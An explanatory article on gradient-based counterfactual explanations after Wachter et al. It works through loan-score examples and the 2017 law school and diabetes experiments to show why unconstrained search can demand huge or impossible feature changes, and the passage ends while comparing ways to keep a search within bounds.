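# Gradient-based counterfactual explanations after Wachter et al.: why unconstrained search can ask for large or impossible changes

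## How gradient search finds a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation tells someone how the facts would have had to differ for an automated decision to come out the other way. In the usual example, a bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the bank would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The explanation does not describe how the model works inside. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, along with a general method for computing such explanations using the same mathematics that trains a neural network. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, credits David Martens and Foster Provost with first using the idea in 2013, on web pages, where the only possible change was to remove words. The 2017 method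 handles any kind of numerical data.

Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. What counts as a good explanation depends on which of these the person wants. If the bank has the wrong salary on file, learning that salary decided the matter is enough to start a complaint. An explanation that changes the applicant's race is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the model's treatment of this person depends on race, and the 2017 paper treats it as such. Advice is more demanding, because an answer that nobody could act on doesn't help the applicant, even if it is true of the model. In *Could Counterfactuals Explain Algorithmic Decisions Without Opening the Black Box?*, an interview about the paper, Mittelstadt, Wachter and colleagues (2018) phrase the applicant's question as "what is the minimum I need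 to do to get there?"

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions such as credit scores. It added that a national court could find an explanation sufficiently clear if it tells people how far different data would have changed the result. The ruling does not require such counterfactuals.

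### Scores, boundaries and slopes

The model in the loan example is a classifier, a function that sorts inputs into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". An input is a list of numbers, one for each feature, such as income, age or existing debt. Many classifiers compute a score f(x) for an input x, then apply a cut-off. The inputs whose score equals the cut-off form the decision boundary. With two features, the boundary is a line or curve that separates refused applicants from approved ones. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) describe the task as finding a small change to the applicant's features that moves her across the boundary.

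The decision boundary can have a complicated shape. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine an applicant whom a model refuses when earning £30,000, would accept at £35,000, and would refuse again above £40,000 because of a change in tax bracket. So a counterfactual describes only one point, and a larger change in the same direction may not work.

The gradient of the score at a point is the list of its slopes there, one per feature: how much the score would rise for a tiny increase in income, how much for a tiny increase in debt, with everything else held still. It shows which way is uphill from where one stands and carries no information about the landscape further off. Gradient descent means making some quantity smaller by taking a small step against its gradient, computing the gradient again at the new place, and stepping again. (The "black box" of the paper's title therefore stays closed only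 for the applicant. Whoever computes the explanation this way needs a model with slopes to follow.)

### The 2017 objective

Training a model means looking for weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, that bring its outputs on a fixed set of examples close to the known answers. Wachter and colleagues turn this round: they hold the weights fixed and let the input move. Given a person's data x and a wanted output y′, they look for an altered input x′ that solves

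arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here "arg min over x′" means the x′ that makes the rest of the expression smallest. The squared gap (f(x′) − y′)² is zero when the model's output for x′ equals the wanted output, and it grows as the output moves away in either direction. The prediction term is this squared gap multiplied by its weight λ (lambda). The distance term d(x, x′) measures how far the altered input is from the original. The "max over λ" is odd because it makes the sum as large as possible, when the aim was to make it small.

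An example with one feature shows what λ does. Suppose the score rises linearly from 0 at £30,000 to the cut-off, 1, at £45,000. Let t be the raise in units of £15,000 and let the distance be t². The sum is then λ(t − 1)² + t², which is smallest at t = λ/(λ + 1). With λ = 1 the search settles halfway, at £37,500, which would still lead to a refusal. With λ = 9 it gets to £43,500, and with λ = 99 to £44,850, but it reaches £45,000 only in the limit as λ goes to infinity.

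The choice of d determines which changes count as small. The plainest candidate is the squared Euclidean distance, the sum over all features k of (x_k − x′_k)². The trouble is units: one pound of income counts for as much as one year of age. As a first choice Wachter and colleagues recommend instead

d(x, x′) = sum over k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, meaning the median of how far the values in the data lie from their own median. Take five incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £100,000. Their median is £30,000, the deviations are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £70,000, and the MAD is £10,000, so a £15,000 raise costs 1.5. If the richest of the five earned a million, the MAD would stay where it is. That resistance to outliers is why the paper prefers it to the more familiar standard deviation.

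Adding up absolute values (the L1 norm, or Manhattan distance) also tends to leave most features unchanged, and people find an explanation with one or two changes easier to read. With squares, the first small change to any feature adds almost nothing to the distance, so the total is smallest when the change is spread thinly over many features. With absolute values, each further unit of change adds as much as the last, so the total is smallest when the change is concentrated where it moves the score most. The measure fails for yes-or-no features, because their MAD is zero and the formula divides by it. Russell later substituted the standard deviation, multiplied by about 1.48 to keep the scales comparable.

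### The search, step by step

The 2017 procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. Start from random values for x′ and some value of λ.
2. Step downhill on the sum of the two terms until it stops falling. The authors use Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks that adapts the size of its steps to the gradients so far. They found that any optimiser capable of training the model did about equally well.
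3. Compare f(x′) with y′. If the gap is too wide, raise λ and solve again.
4. Repeat from other random starts and keep the x′ that does best on the objective. The runners-up can serve as alternative explanations.

What counts as "too wide" in step 3 is a choice. For a model of diabetes risk, Wachter et al. asked what changes would give a patient a score of 0.5 and reported changes that give 0.51.

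What happens inside step 2 explains a good deal of the method's later record. For feature k, the slope of the sum is

2λ(f(x′) − y′) × (slope of f in feature k) + (slope of d in feature k)

The term weighted by λ changes the input to bring the score closer to the target, while the distance term pulls the input back towards x. The gradient of the λ term is a product that includes the slope of the score. Where the score is flat, that gradient is zero, whatever the value of λ and however far the score is from the target.

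Russell, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, was criticising the procedure by early 2019. A tight match to the target needs a large λ, which makes the objective form a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary, a shape known to give optimisers trouble. The MAD-weighted distance makes this harder because it tends to put the lowest point at a kink, where the slope jumps. For linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the features, he replaced gradient search with an integer-programming solver, which treats the wanted outcome as a hard constraint. This method depends on the model's simple form, and gradient search is still used for neural networks. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), for example, generates its counterfactuals by gradient descent as the 2017 paper proposed.

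### What the formula leaves out

Hold some x′ fixed and let λ grow. If the output misses the target by any amount at all, the squared gap is a positive number, and multiplying it by an ever larger λ sends the total to infinity. If the output hits the target, the gap is zero, λ multiplies nothing, and d(x, x′) is all that remains. Every miss is infinitely costly, then, and every hit costs exactly its distance. Minimising over x′ comes to the same thing as

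minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

which is how Russell states the problem, and Verma and colleagues present the λ version as a conversion of it into a form that gradient descent can handle.

Distance in this problem ranks the inputs that hit the target but doesn't rule any of them out. In the toy case, the nearest such input is £45,000. If the score had climbed ten times more slowly, the nearest would be £180,000, and that would be the solution. The formula has no upper limit on d, and it doesn't include the judgement an applicant would make at once, that no loan is worth waiting for a sixfold salary.

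A fixed λ would behave differently. In the slow-climbing case with λ = 1, the sum is lowest at a raise of about £1,500, because any larger raise adds more to the distance term than it takes off the prediction term. That raise isn't enough to get the loan. Wachter and colleagues give up this compromise for a good reason, since an explanation of the form "with this change you would have succeeded" is false if the change falls short. As a result, the method pursues the target however far away it is. The constraint is also an equality, so if someone sets y′ = 1 for a score that approaches 1 without ever reaching it, the problem has no solution, and raising λ can keep driving the search deeper into the approved region.

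The formula also contains no test of whether x′ could exist. The search covers every list of numbers of the right length, including lists with a negative age or, as in the paper's law school example, a race of 0.1 when the data contain only 0 and 1. Staying close to x helps, but even a point very close to x can describe a person who couldn't exist.

Wachter et al. knew this, and point out that their search is closely related to work on adversarial perturbations, which are barely visible changes to an image that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Such images seem to lie just outside the space of real ones. Wachter et al. conclude that it is at least as important for a solution to come from a "possible world" as to be close, and they say that counterfactuals need more research before they can reliably explain image classifications. However, their objective has no term that favors possible solutions.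 They also treat features as independent, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that independence is a sensible assumption for someone checking a file for errors. The argument seems right for checking errors but is much weaker for advice, because earning a new degree also means getting some years older.

### Three ways to go wrong

Researchers now mostly agree on what to call the relevant properties, but less on how to measure them. Validity is the share of returned inputs that the model classifies as wanted. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) and *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) both compute it by dividing the number of such inputs by the number of cases.

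Plausibility is how closely a counterfactual resembles real examples, and papers measure it differently. Leofante and colleagues use the Local Outlier Factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours. The factor is near 1 for a point among the data and much larger for an outlier. *Fair Recourse for All* passes the counterfactual through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its inputs, and treats a poor reproduction as a sign that the input is unrealistic. *Counterfactual Training* requires that the counterfactual x′ very probably belong to the distribution of inputs in the wanted class.

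A change is feasible if it obeys stated rules about possible values, fixed features, permitted directions and dependencies between features. Many papers call some or all of this actionability. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, give as examples the rules that age cannot fall and that a higher level of education must come with a higher age. Their definition of a feasible counterfactual also requires it to be valid, but keeping the two separate is more convenient because a search can fail on either one alone. Feasibility also differs from plausibility. As Markou and colleagues note, an input can satisfy every rule and still lie far from all the data. For example, a 90-year-old in the first year of an apprenticeship is possible but very unusual.

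The Wachter method can fail in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

The search may return no valid counterfactual even though one exists, perhaps close by, because gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, a point lower than everything immediately around it but not the lowest overall. Russell writes that as λ tends to infinity, the search reaches either an input that meets the target or a local minimum of the squared gap. When Leofante and colleagues ran ten methods on inputs with some values missing, only the Wachter method sometimes returned an input on the wrong side of the boundary. Random restarts reduce the risk but do not remove it.

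The search may also return a valid counterfactual that is very far from the original input, even when the optimiser has worked perfectly. The salary of £180,000 is the correct solution to the problem as posed, and a better optimiser would only find it faster.

The last possibility is that the search returns a valid counterfactual that is close to the original but impossible or unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reports that results are often implausible without added constraints. Again the fault lies in the problem given to the optimiser, so the problem has to change. One option is a bounded search, which looks for x′ only within an allowed region, such as a range for each feature. Another is a feasibility term, which adds a penalty to the objective for unrealistic or impermissible changes without forbidding them. Verma and colleagues show that the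 field has added both over time, first restricting x′ to changes a person can make, then adding penalties for changing many features and for straying from the training data.

These repairs can make the counterfactual more distant. Verma and colleagues illustrate this with an applicant who can cross the boundary by a short route that ends away from all the data or a longer one that stays among them. A penalty for leaving the data makes the search choose the longer route. A hard restriction removes candidates, so the nearest one left is at least as far away as before, and there may be none left. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that a method that insists on actionability may find no counterfactual. Sometimes that is the correct result. For example, if a model refuses a man purely because he is over 60, a search that may not lower his age should find no counterfactual.

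## A loan score with two features: when the nearest boundary is far away

In the one-feature example, the score climbed so slowly that the correct solution was an enormous raise. A two-feature example, still small enough to solve by hand, shows what determines the size of the change.

Suppose a bank scores applicants on their income and their years in the current job. Among its past applicants, income averages £40,000 with a standard deviation of £12,500, and time in the job averages seven years with a standard deviation of five. The bank standardises both features, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so an income of £52,500 becomes 1 and an income of £27,500 becomes −1. The score is a weighted sum:

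f(x) = w·x + b = 0.8 × (income) + 0.6 × (years in job) + b

with b = 0 for now. The model is a logistic regression, so it turns the score into a probability of repayment by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the bank lends from there upwards.

The applicant earns £20,000 and started her job a year ago. Her standardised features are −1.6 and −1.2, so her score is −1.28 − 0.72 = −2 and her predicted chance of repaying is 12%. Let m be the target score minus the current score. With the target at the cut-off, m = 2.

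### Solving for the nearest change

Write δ for the change x′ − x and ‖δ‖ for its length, the square root of δ₁² + δ₂². Because the score is linear, a change of δ adds exactly w·δ to it. With squared Euclidean distance, the quantity to minimise at a fixed λ is

λ(w·δ − m)² + ‖δ‖²

As a function of δ this is a bowl with a single lowest point, and the slopes there are zero:

2λ(w·δ − m)w + 2δ = 0, which gives δ = λ(m − w·δ)w

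The bracket is a single number, so δ must be some multiple of w. In other words, the best change runs straight up the gradient of the score. Putting δ = cw into the equation gives c = λ(m − c‖w‖²), and solving for c gives

δ = m w / (1/λ + ‖w‖²)

After this change the score still misses the target by m / (1 + λ‖w‖²). As λ grows, this shortfall shrinks towards zero and the length of the change approaches

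|m| / ‖w‖

which is the score gap divided by the steepness of the score.

No search method can find a counterfactual closer than this distance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change δ in the features can change a linear score by at most ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖, so changing the score by m requires a δ at least |m| / ‖w‖ long.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive the same minimiser. They put the weight on the distance term, so their λ is 1/λ here, and it has to shrink for the search to get closer to the target. (In simplifying the formula they lose a factor of one over their weight, and so arrive at an "optimal" weight of ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1) that supposedly hits the target exactly. For this bank's score, that would mean dividing by zero. Their limiting change, m w/‖w‖², is correct.)

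For the bank's score, ‖w‖ = √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. At λ = 1, 10 and 100, the change is 1.00, 1.82 and 1.98 standard deviations long, approaching a limit of 2. At that limit, δ = (1.6, 1.2), so the applicant needs £20,000 more income and six more years in the job. This is a large change, but it describes an ordinary person, with average income and time in the job for an applicant.

At every finite λ, her score stays just below the cut-off of 0. With λ = 100 it is −0.02, a probability of 0.495, and the bank still refuses. An easy remedy is to aim slightly past the cut-off. With a target score of 0.1, any λ of 20 or more brings her score to 0 or above, and the overshoot adds at most a tenth of a standard deviation to the change she has to make.

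### The same applicant with a flatter score

Dividing both weights by ten gives 0.08 and 0.06, and setting b = −1.8 keeps the applicant's score at −2. Her features, 12% predicted probability and score gap are unchanged, but ‖w‖ is now 0.1, so the limiting distance is 2/0.1 = 20 standard deviations.

| λ | Original weights: length of change | Original weights: shortfall | Weights ÷ 10: length of change | Weights ÷ 10: shortfall |
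|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.002 | 18.18 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.0002 | 19.80 | 0.02 |
| limit | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The limiting change is (16, 12), or £200,000 more income and 60 more years in the job. So the nearest approved applicant earns £220,000 and has worked for the same employer for 61 years.

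The shortfall depends only on m and the product λ‖w‖², so a score that is ten times flatter needs a λ a hundred times larger to get equally close. As in the one-feature example, a fixed λ of 1 gives too small a change. With the flat score, the change is about £2,000 more income and another seven months in the job, which raises her score only from −2 to −1.98.

For this kind of model, an exact solver can confirm that the optimiser is not causing the large change. In *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2019) examine how to compute the nearest counterfactual for common model types. For any model with a flat decision boundary, including logistic regression, they impose the wanted class as a constraint, as Russell did. The problem is then a linear program if the distance is a weighted L1 norm, and a convex quadratic program if it is Euclidean. Standard solvers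 find the global minimum of either. Given the flat score, such a solver would return the same 20 standard deviations. Gradient descent would too, because the objective has only one minimum and every random restart reaches it.

A real model is unlikely to be flat in every direction, because then it would barely distinguish between applicants. More often, the score depends heavily on something the search is not allowed to change. Suppose the constant of −1.8 comes from a third standardised feature, the applicant's record of past bankruptcy, with a weight of 1. If the search can change all three features, the gradient has length √(0.01 + 1) ≈ 1.005 and the nearest counterfactual is 1.99 standard deviations away, with nearly all of the change being a cleaner bankruptcy record. If the search cannot change the record, the distance is 20 again. The distance depends on how steep the score is over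 the features the search can change, and that steepness can be tiny even when the score is very steep overall.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, worry that explanations that focus on what is easiest to change might hide that a decision depended largely on something fixed. Here the size of the requested change makes that dependence visible. Someone who reads "£220,000 and 61 years" as a diagnosis learns that income and time in the job had almost nothing to do with the refusal. The answer is useless as advice, and a search that kept both features within the range of real applicants would find no counterfactual.

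### How much approval to ask for

So far the target has been the cut-off, but whoever runs the search may prefer a safer margin. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so m rises from 2 to about 4.2. With the original weights, the distance rises from 2 to 4.2 standard deviations, and the applicant would need roughly £62,000 and thirteen and a half years in the job, instead of £40,000 and seven years. With the flat weights, the distance rises from 20 to 42 standard deviations. For a probability of 0.99, m is about 6.6, and it grows without limit, by about 2.3 for each further nine in the probability.

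Some margin beyond the boundary is useful because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, lenders routinely retrain their credit models. A person who lands exactly on today's boundary may be on the wrong side of next year's. (They note that Wachter and colleagues would have the law treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if the model has since changed.) A margin of half a point of score requires a further change of half a standard deviation with the original weights and five with the flat ones. People whose counterfactual was already far away must therefore make the largest additional change to make it robust.

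With one linear score, δ always points along w, so getting a better outcome means going further in the same direction. But a bank also decides what interest to charge, and Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who only wants a loan at a low rate. She might learn from an explanation that raising her income and leaving her debt alone would get her a high-rate loan, but not what would get her a low-rate one. If the low-rate loan depends on a different mix of features, its w points in a different direction, and she can't find the change she needs by extending the first one.

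### Changing the yardstick

The MAD-weighted L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend gives a different answer. To keep the numbers simple, take each MAD to be one standard deviation. (For bell-shaped data it would be nearer 0.67.) The objective becomes

λ(w·δ − m)² + |δ₁|/MAD₁ + |δ₂|/MAD₂

Changing feature j by one unit of this distance moves it by MAD_j and can raise the score by |w_j| × MAD_j. That is 0.8 for income and 0.6 for years in the job. Because these rates are constant, only the feature with the largest |w_j| × MAD_j changes, which here is income. In the limit, income rises by 2/0.8 = 2.5 standard deviations, so the applicant needs a raise of £31,250 and can stay at one year in the job. The earlier Euclidean answer, (1.6, 1.2), has a length of 2.8 under this distance. With the flat weights, income has to rise by 25 standard deviations, or £312,500.

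Changing the norm therefore gives a simpler explanation but does not bring the boundary any closer. If anything, the change to the single feature is more extreme, because that feature alone has to move the score to the boundary.

The MAD helps determine which feature moves but not how far, because the size of the move, m/w_j, doesn't contain it. Suppose job tenure varied a little more in the bank's data, so that its MAD was one and a half standard deviations. Tenure would then add 0.9 to the score per unit of distance, more than income does. The explanation would switch from a raise of £31,250 to almost 17 more years in the job, although the model and the applicant hadn't changed.

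Barocas and colleagues object to this on principle. They imagine two lenders, one whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job and another whose data make $10,000 equivalent to a year. Suppose an applicant would qualify with either $7,500 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender counts the raise as 1.5 years, so it advises her to wait the year. The second counts it as 0.75 years, so it advises her to get the raise. Neither considers which change is harder for her. Barocas and colleagues would rather measure distance by the money, effort or time a change takes, but this differs from person to person, and a lender would have to learn a good deal about someone's life to know it.

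The L1 distance also reacts differently to λ. With squared distance, even a tiny λ produces some movement. With absolute values it may produce none. At the starting point, moving feature j reduces the prediction term at a rate of 2λ|m||w_j| and adds 1/MAD_j to the distance, so nothing moves at all until

2λ|m||w_j|MAD_j > 1

for at least one feature. With the original weights that takes a λ above 0.31, and with the flat ones a λ above 3.1. Below the threshold the minimum is the applicant exactly as she is. Above it, the remaining shortfall is 1/(2λ|w_j|MAD_j), whatever the original gap was. So with the flat weights, someone who tries λ = 1 gets no change whatever, and at λ = 10 the answer is a raise of about £215,000, which still falls short. It would be easy to mistake this for an unstable optimiser.

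The DiCE tutorial *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* has an example of scaling on real data. DiCE is an open-source library that generates several counterfactuals at once. The model in the example predicts high or low income from census records, and the query is a 22-year-old woman who works 45 hours a week. By default, DiCE rescales each continuous feature to run from 0 to 1 and then divides distances by the MAD. The resulting weights make age about seven times harder to change than a categorical feature such as occupation, and weekly hours about three times harder than age. The tutorial acknowledges that this sounds odd, since nobody can change their age. The weights only reflect that ages vary more than working hours in the data.

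With both weights set to 1 instead, most of the tutorial's counterfactuals had age and hours at the limits of their permitted ranges (17 to 90 years and 1 to 99 hours). The small penalty for changing these features is probably not the whole explanation, because DiCE's objective also rewards counterfactuals for differing from each other, which pushes some of them outwards. Still, DiCE's own remedy is to divide by the MAD.

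### When most people share one value

The MAD of a feature is zero whenever more than half of the people in the data have the same value. This can happen with counts as well as yes-or-no features, and often does. If seven of ten past applicants have missed no loan payments and the others have missed one, two and five, the median is 0 and so is the MAD. Dividing by the MAD then makes the distance infinite for any change to this feature and gives 0/0, which is undefined, for no change.

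Treating the infinite penalty as a ban on changing the feature would be strange. Missed payments may be what the bank cares about most because they are rare, and a feature that hardly varies in the population can still decide the outcome for the few people who differ.

So software has to replace the zero with some number, and the choice can change the explanation. For example, we can return to the original weights and add missed payments as a third standardised feature with a weight of −1.2, adjusting b to keep the applicant's score at −2. The applicant has five missed payments. If the replacement MAD is r standard deviations, reducing missed payments raises her score by 1.2r per unit of distance, while increasing income raises it by 0.8. With r = 1, the explanation is that she should have missed two or three fewer payments. With r = 0.5, it is that she should earn £31,250 more. The explanation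 switches at r = 2/3, and the data don't determine whether r should be above or below that value.

DiCE has a function that replaces any MAD of zero or less with "a practical value". It can also warn the user about such features when the weights are inverse MADs. If the user supplies the range of each feature but no training data, every MAD defaults to 1. On features rescaled to between 0 and 1, this gives the same equal weights that sent age and working hours to their limits in the tutorial. Russell's substitute, the standard deviation times about 1.48, corresponds to r = 1.48 here and would lead the search to change the missed payments. Artelt and Hammer require every weight to be positive, and mention setting them all to 1 as an option for someone who has no access to the data. All of these keep the program running, but someone who knows what a feature means still has to choose a sensible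 value for it.

### When the slope changes on the way

A neural network's gradient changes with the input, so no single w applies everywhere. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore treat the score as linear near the input and use the gradient there as w. Dividing the score gap by the length of that gradient gives a first estimate of the distance. DeepFool, an algorithm for fooling image classifiers, solves nearly the same problem. It takes this step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats until the label flips.

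For many networks, the hand calculation is exact over short distances. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Before the last step turns it into a probability, the score of such a network is linear within each region of the input space. Each region has its own w and b, so the formulas above hold until the path crosses into another region.

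If the slope changes along the way, the first estimate of the distance, which divides the gap by the starting slope, can be too low or too high. Suppose the gap is 2 and the slope for one feature is 1 for the first standard deviation and 0.1 after that. The estimate is 2 standard deviations, but the true distance is 11. With the two slopes swapped, the estimate is 20 and the true distance is 2.9. The slope can also change sign. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. An applicant with one year could follow the rising score to four years without reaching the cut-off.

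It also matters which output the search uses. In the bank's original model the true distance is 2. Measured in probabilities instead of scores, the applicant's gap is 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38, and the gradient of the probability has length 0.105, so the same estimate gives 3.6. For someone with a score of −6 it gives about 200, when the boundary is really 6 standard deviations away. The probability curve is almost flat out there, and the score underneath it is as steep as ever. (This flatness can also stall the search.)

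Part of the result holds for any differentiable model. If the gradient's length never exceeds L, the score can rise by at most L per unit of distance, so any counterfactual must be at least |m|/L away. A network whose score depends only weakly on the features that may change will therefore require a large change in them, as the flat loan score did.

The guarantee that the search has found the nearest point does not carry over. Artelt and Hammer find that the constraint is no longer convex even for quadratic discriminant analysis, a classical method with curved boundaries. They use an approximation instead, or a reformulation that gives an equivalent solution when there are only two classes. Gradient search on a neural network has no such guarantee. If it returns a change of 20 standard deviations, the nearest boundary may really be that far away, or the search may have missed a closer one.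 A quick test is to evaluate the model at points along the straight line from the original input to the counterfactual. If the decision flips earlier on that line, a closer counterfactual exists. If it doesn't, there may still be a closer one in another direction.

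## The 2017 law school example: impossible values and the first bounds

The loan applicant with 61 years in one job is an invented example, but Wachter and colleagues reported stranger results from real data in the first experiment of their 2017 paper.

The data come from a 1991 survey of 163 law schools by the US Law School Admission Council. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units each predicts a student's average first-year grade from three inputs: race, entrance exam (LSAT) score, and earlier grade point average (GPA). (The paper gives the network 941 weights, which matches three hidden layers of 20. Two would need only 521.) Race is 1 for students who identified as black and 0 for everyone else. Predicted grades are standardised so that 0 is the average. Wachter et al. asked what would have to change for each of four students to have a predicted grade of 0.

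| Student (predicted grade) | Feature | Original | Plain Euclidean search | Race fixed at 0 or 1 | Race fixed, distance rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (−0.19) | Race | 0 | −0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| | Exam | 30.5 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 33.0 |
| | GPA | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Second (0.26) | Race | 0 | 2.02 | 0 | 0 |
| | Exam | 36 | 39.2 | 38.2 | 32.3 |
| | GPA | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Third (0.11) | Race | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
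| | Exam | 36 | 35.8 | 35.4 | 34.1 |
| | GPA | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Fourth (0.11) | Race | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| | Exam | 36 | 35.8 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| | GPA | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

These figures are from the first preprint, of November 2017. The article Wachter and colleagues published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in May 2018 uses five other students, so its numbers differ, but the problem is the same.

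### A race of −0.65

The network can compute a grade for any three numbers, including a race code of 0.001, which no student could have. Gradient descent treats the race code as a quantity, like exam points, although in the survey it is only a label. The slope for race at 0 is the rate at which the predicted grade changes as the code increases slightly. The first student's predicted grade is below average, and the network predicts lower grades as the code rises towards 1, so the search raises the grade by moving the code below 0.

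As in the loan example, the nearest change under a linear score and Euclidean distance is proportional to the slopes. If the network is roughly linear near the first student, the changes of −0.65, 0.2 and 0.4 mean that one unit of race affects the prediction about three times as much as one exam point. Race then accounts for 0.65² / (0.65² + 0.2² + 0.4²), or 68%, of the rise in the predicted grade, even though it is the only feature for which a fraction is meaningless. The share is about the same for the third and fourth students.

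The plain search also failed to find the closest counterfactual for the second student. It moved a distance of 4.0, but the point with race fixed at 0 is only 3.5 away, and the plain search could have reached that point too. Removing a restriction can't make the optimum worse, so the plain search must have stopped at a local minimum.

### Fixing race moves the problem to the grades

Wachter and colleagues first consider keeping each value within a range such as 0 to 1, as researchers who study adversarial images usually do. Limiting race this way would rule out −0.65 and 2.02 but still allow 0.49 and 0.53. So they ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the nearer result. In all four cases, the nearer result was the one with race fixed at 0.

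The GPA then went from 3.3 to 4.4 for the first student and from 3.9 to 1.2 for the second. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that GPAs in the law school data run from 1.5 to 4.0, so neither 4.4 nor 1.2 occurs there.

The linear formula predicts this shift fairly well. When race is held fixed, the other two features must supply the whole change, so their changes grow by a factor of ‖w‖² divided by the same sum of squared weights without race. For the first student the factor is 3.1, which predicts 1.2 more GPA points and 0.6 more exam points. The search found 1.1 and 0.7. For the third student the formula predicts falls of 0.85 and 0.57, and the search found 0.8 and 0.6. The target stays the same when a feature is fixed, so correcting one feature can push another to an impossible value, and this may continue until every feature has a limit.

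The second student's new counterfactual is also odd because it raises the exam score while sharply lowering the GPA, even though the aim is a lower predicted grade. At a minimum of the sum, each feature's change is proportional to the slope at the counterfactual. So if the search had converged, the network must predict lower grades for higher exam scores around a GPA of 1.2. No student in the data had a GPA that low, so no training example corrected the network's predictions there.

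### Rescaling the distance

Wachter and colleagues blame the large GPA changes on the distance function. Plain Euclidean distance treats a change of one GPA point the same as a change of one exam point. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) reports that the middle half of students in this survey had GPAs between 3 and 3.5 and exam scores between 33 and 41. One point is therefore twice the width of that GPA range but only an eighth of the width of the exam range.

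Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation gives the last column of the table. The exam score now changes by two to four points, and the GPA changes for only one student, by 0.1.

The effect is this strong because each change depends on the square of the feature's standard deviation. For a linear score, minimising the sum of δ_k²/σ_k² gives changes δ_k proportional to w_k σ_k², where σ_k is the standard deviation of feature k. If the data are bell-shaped, the middle halves above imply standard deviations of about 5.9 exam points and 0.37 GPA points, a ratio of 16. Relative to the exam score, the GPA should therefore move about 1/256 as much as before. The third student's GPA would fall by about 0.01, which is too small to show in the table.

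The counterfactuals also stopped changing race, even in runs where it could take any value. Only 6% of the students identified as black, so the standard deviation of the race code is about 0.24, and the distance function heavily penalizes a change of one full unit. "Three more exam points" is much better advice than a race of −0.65, but it is worse evidence about the network because it gives the applicant no hint that race affected the prediction.

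In the published article, race does appear in the explanations for the two black students. Russell reports that one needed an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28, the other needed 35.8 instead of 28.5, and both would also have had to be white. The explanations for the other three students mention only the exam. Russell points out that this approach revealed the racial bias only through the explanations for black students, and that if the bias had been slightly weaker, the approach might never have revealed it.

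### Caps in the diabetes example

In the second experiment in the 2017 paper, a similar network estimates the risk of diabetes for women of the Pima people from ten inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. Wachter et al. used the L1 norm and, from the start, kept every variable within its range in the training data. The explanations are short. One patient would have had a score of 0.51 with an insulin level of 154.3, and another with a level of 169.5. A third would have needed a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5 for the same score.

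These values are at least within the range seen in real patients. But the paper doesn't report the patients' actual levels, so we can't tell whether the changes are small. It also doesn't report a run without caps, so the L1 norm, rather than the caps, could explain why the values are realistic.

A similar cap on GPA would have removed the 4.4 in the law school example. Judging by the relative effects of GPA and exam score on the network's prediction, the first student's counterfactual would have had a GPA of exactly 4.0 and an exam score of about 32. Those values are possible, but going from a GPA of 3.3 to 4.0 is still a large change.

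### How to keep a search within a range

The simplest way to apply a limit is to run the search without it, then clip the result by setting any value beyond the limit to the limit. Clipping can reverse the change in decision that the search found. In the loan example with the original weights, the applicant needs 1.6 standard deviations more income and 1.2 standard deviations more years in the job. If her income can rise by at most 1.5 standard deviations, clipping it leaves her score at −0.08, and the bank still refuses. A search that applied the limit throughout would have made up the difference with eight more months in the job, and the bank would have approved her.

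*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a paper on adversarial images, compares three better ways.

Projected gradient descent clips the values to the allowed range after each gradient step. This can work poorly with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, such as Adam, which Wachter and colleagues used. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, so its next step after a clip still reflects movement that the clip cancelled.

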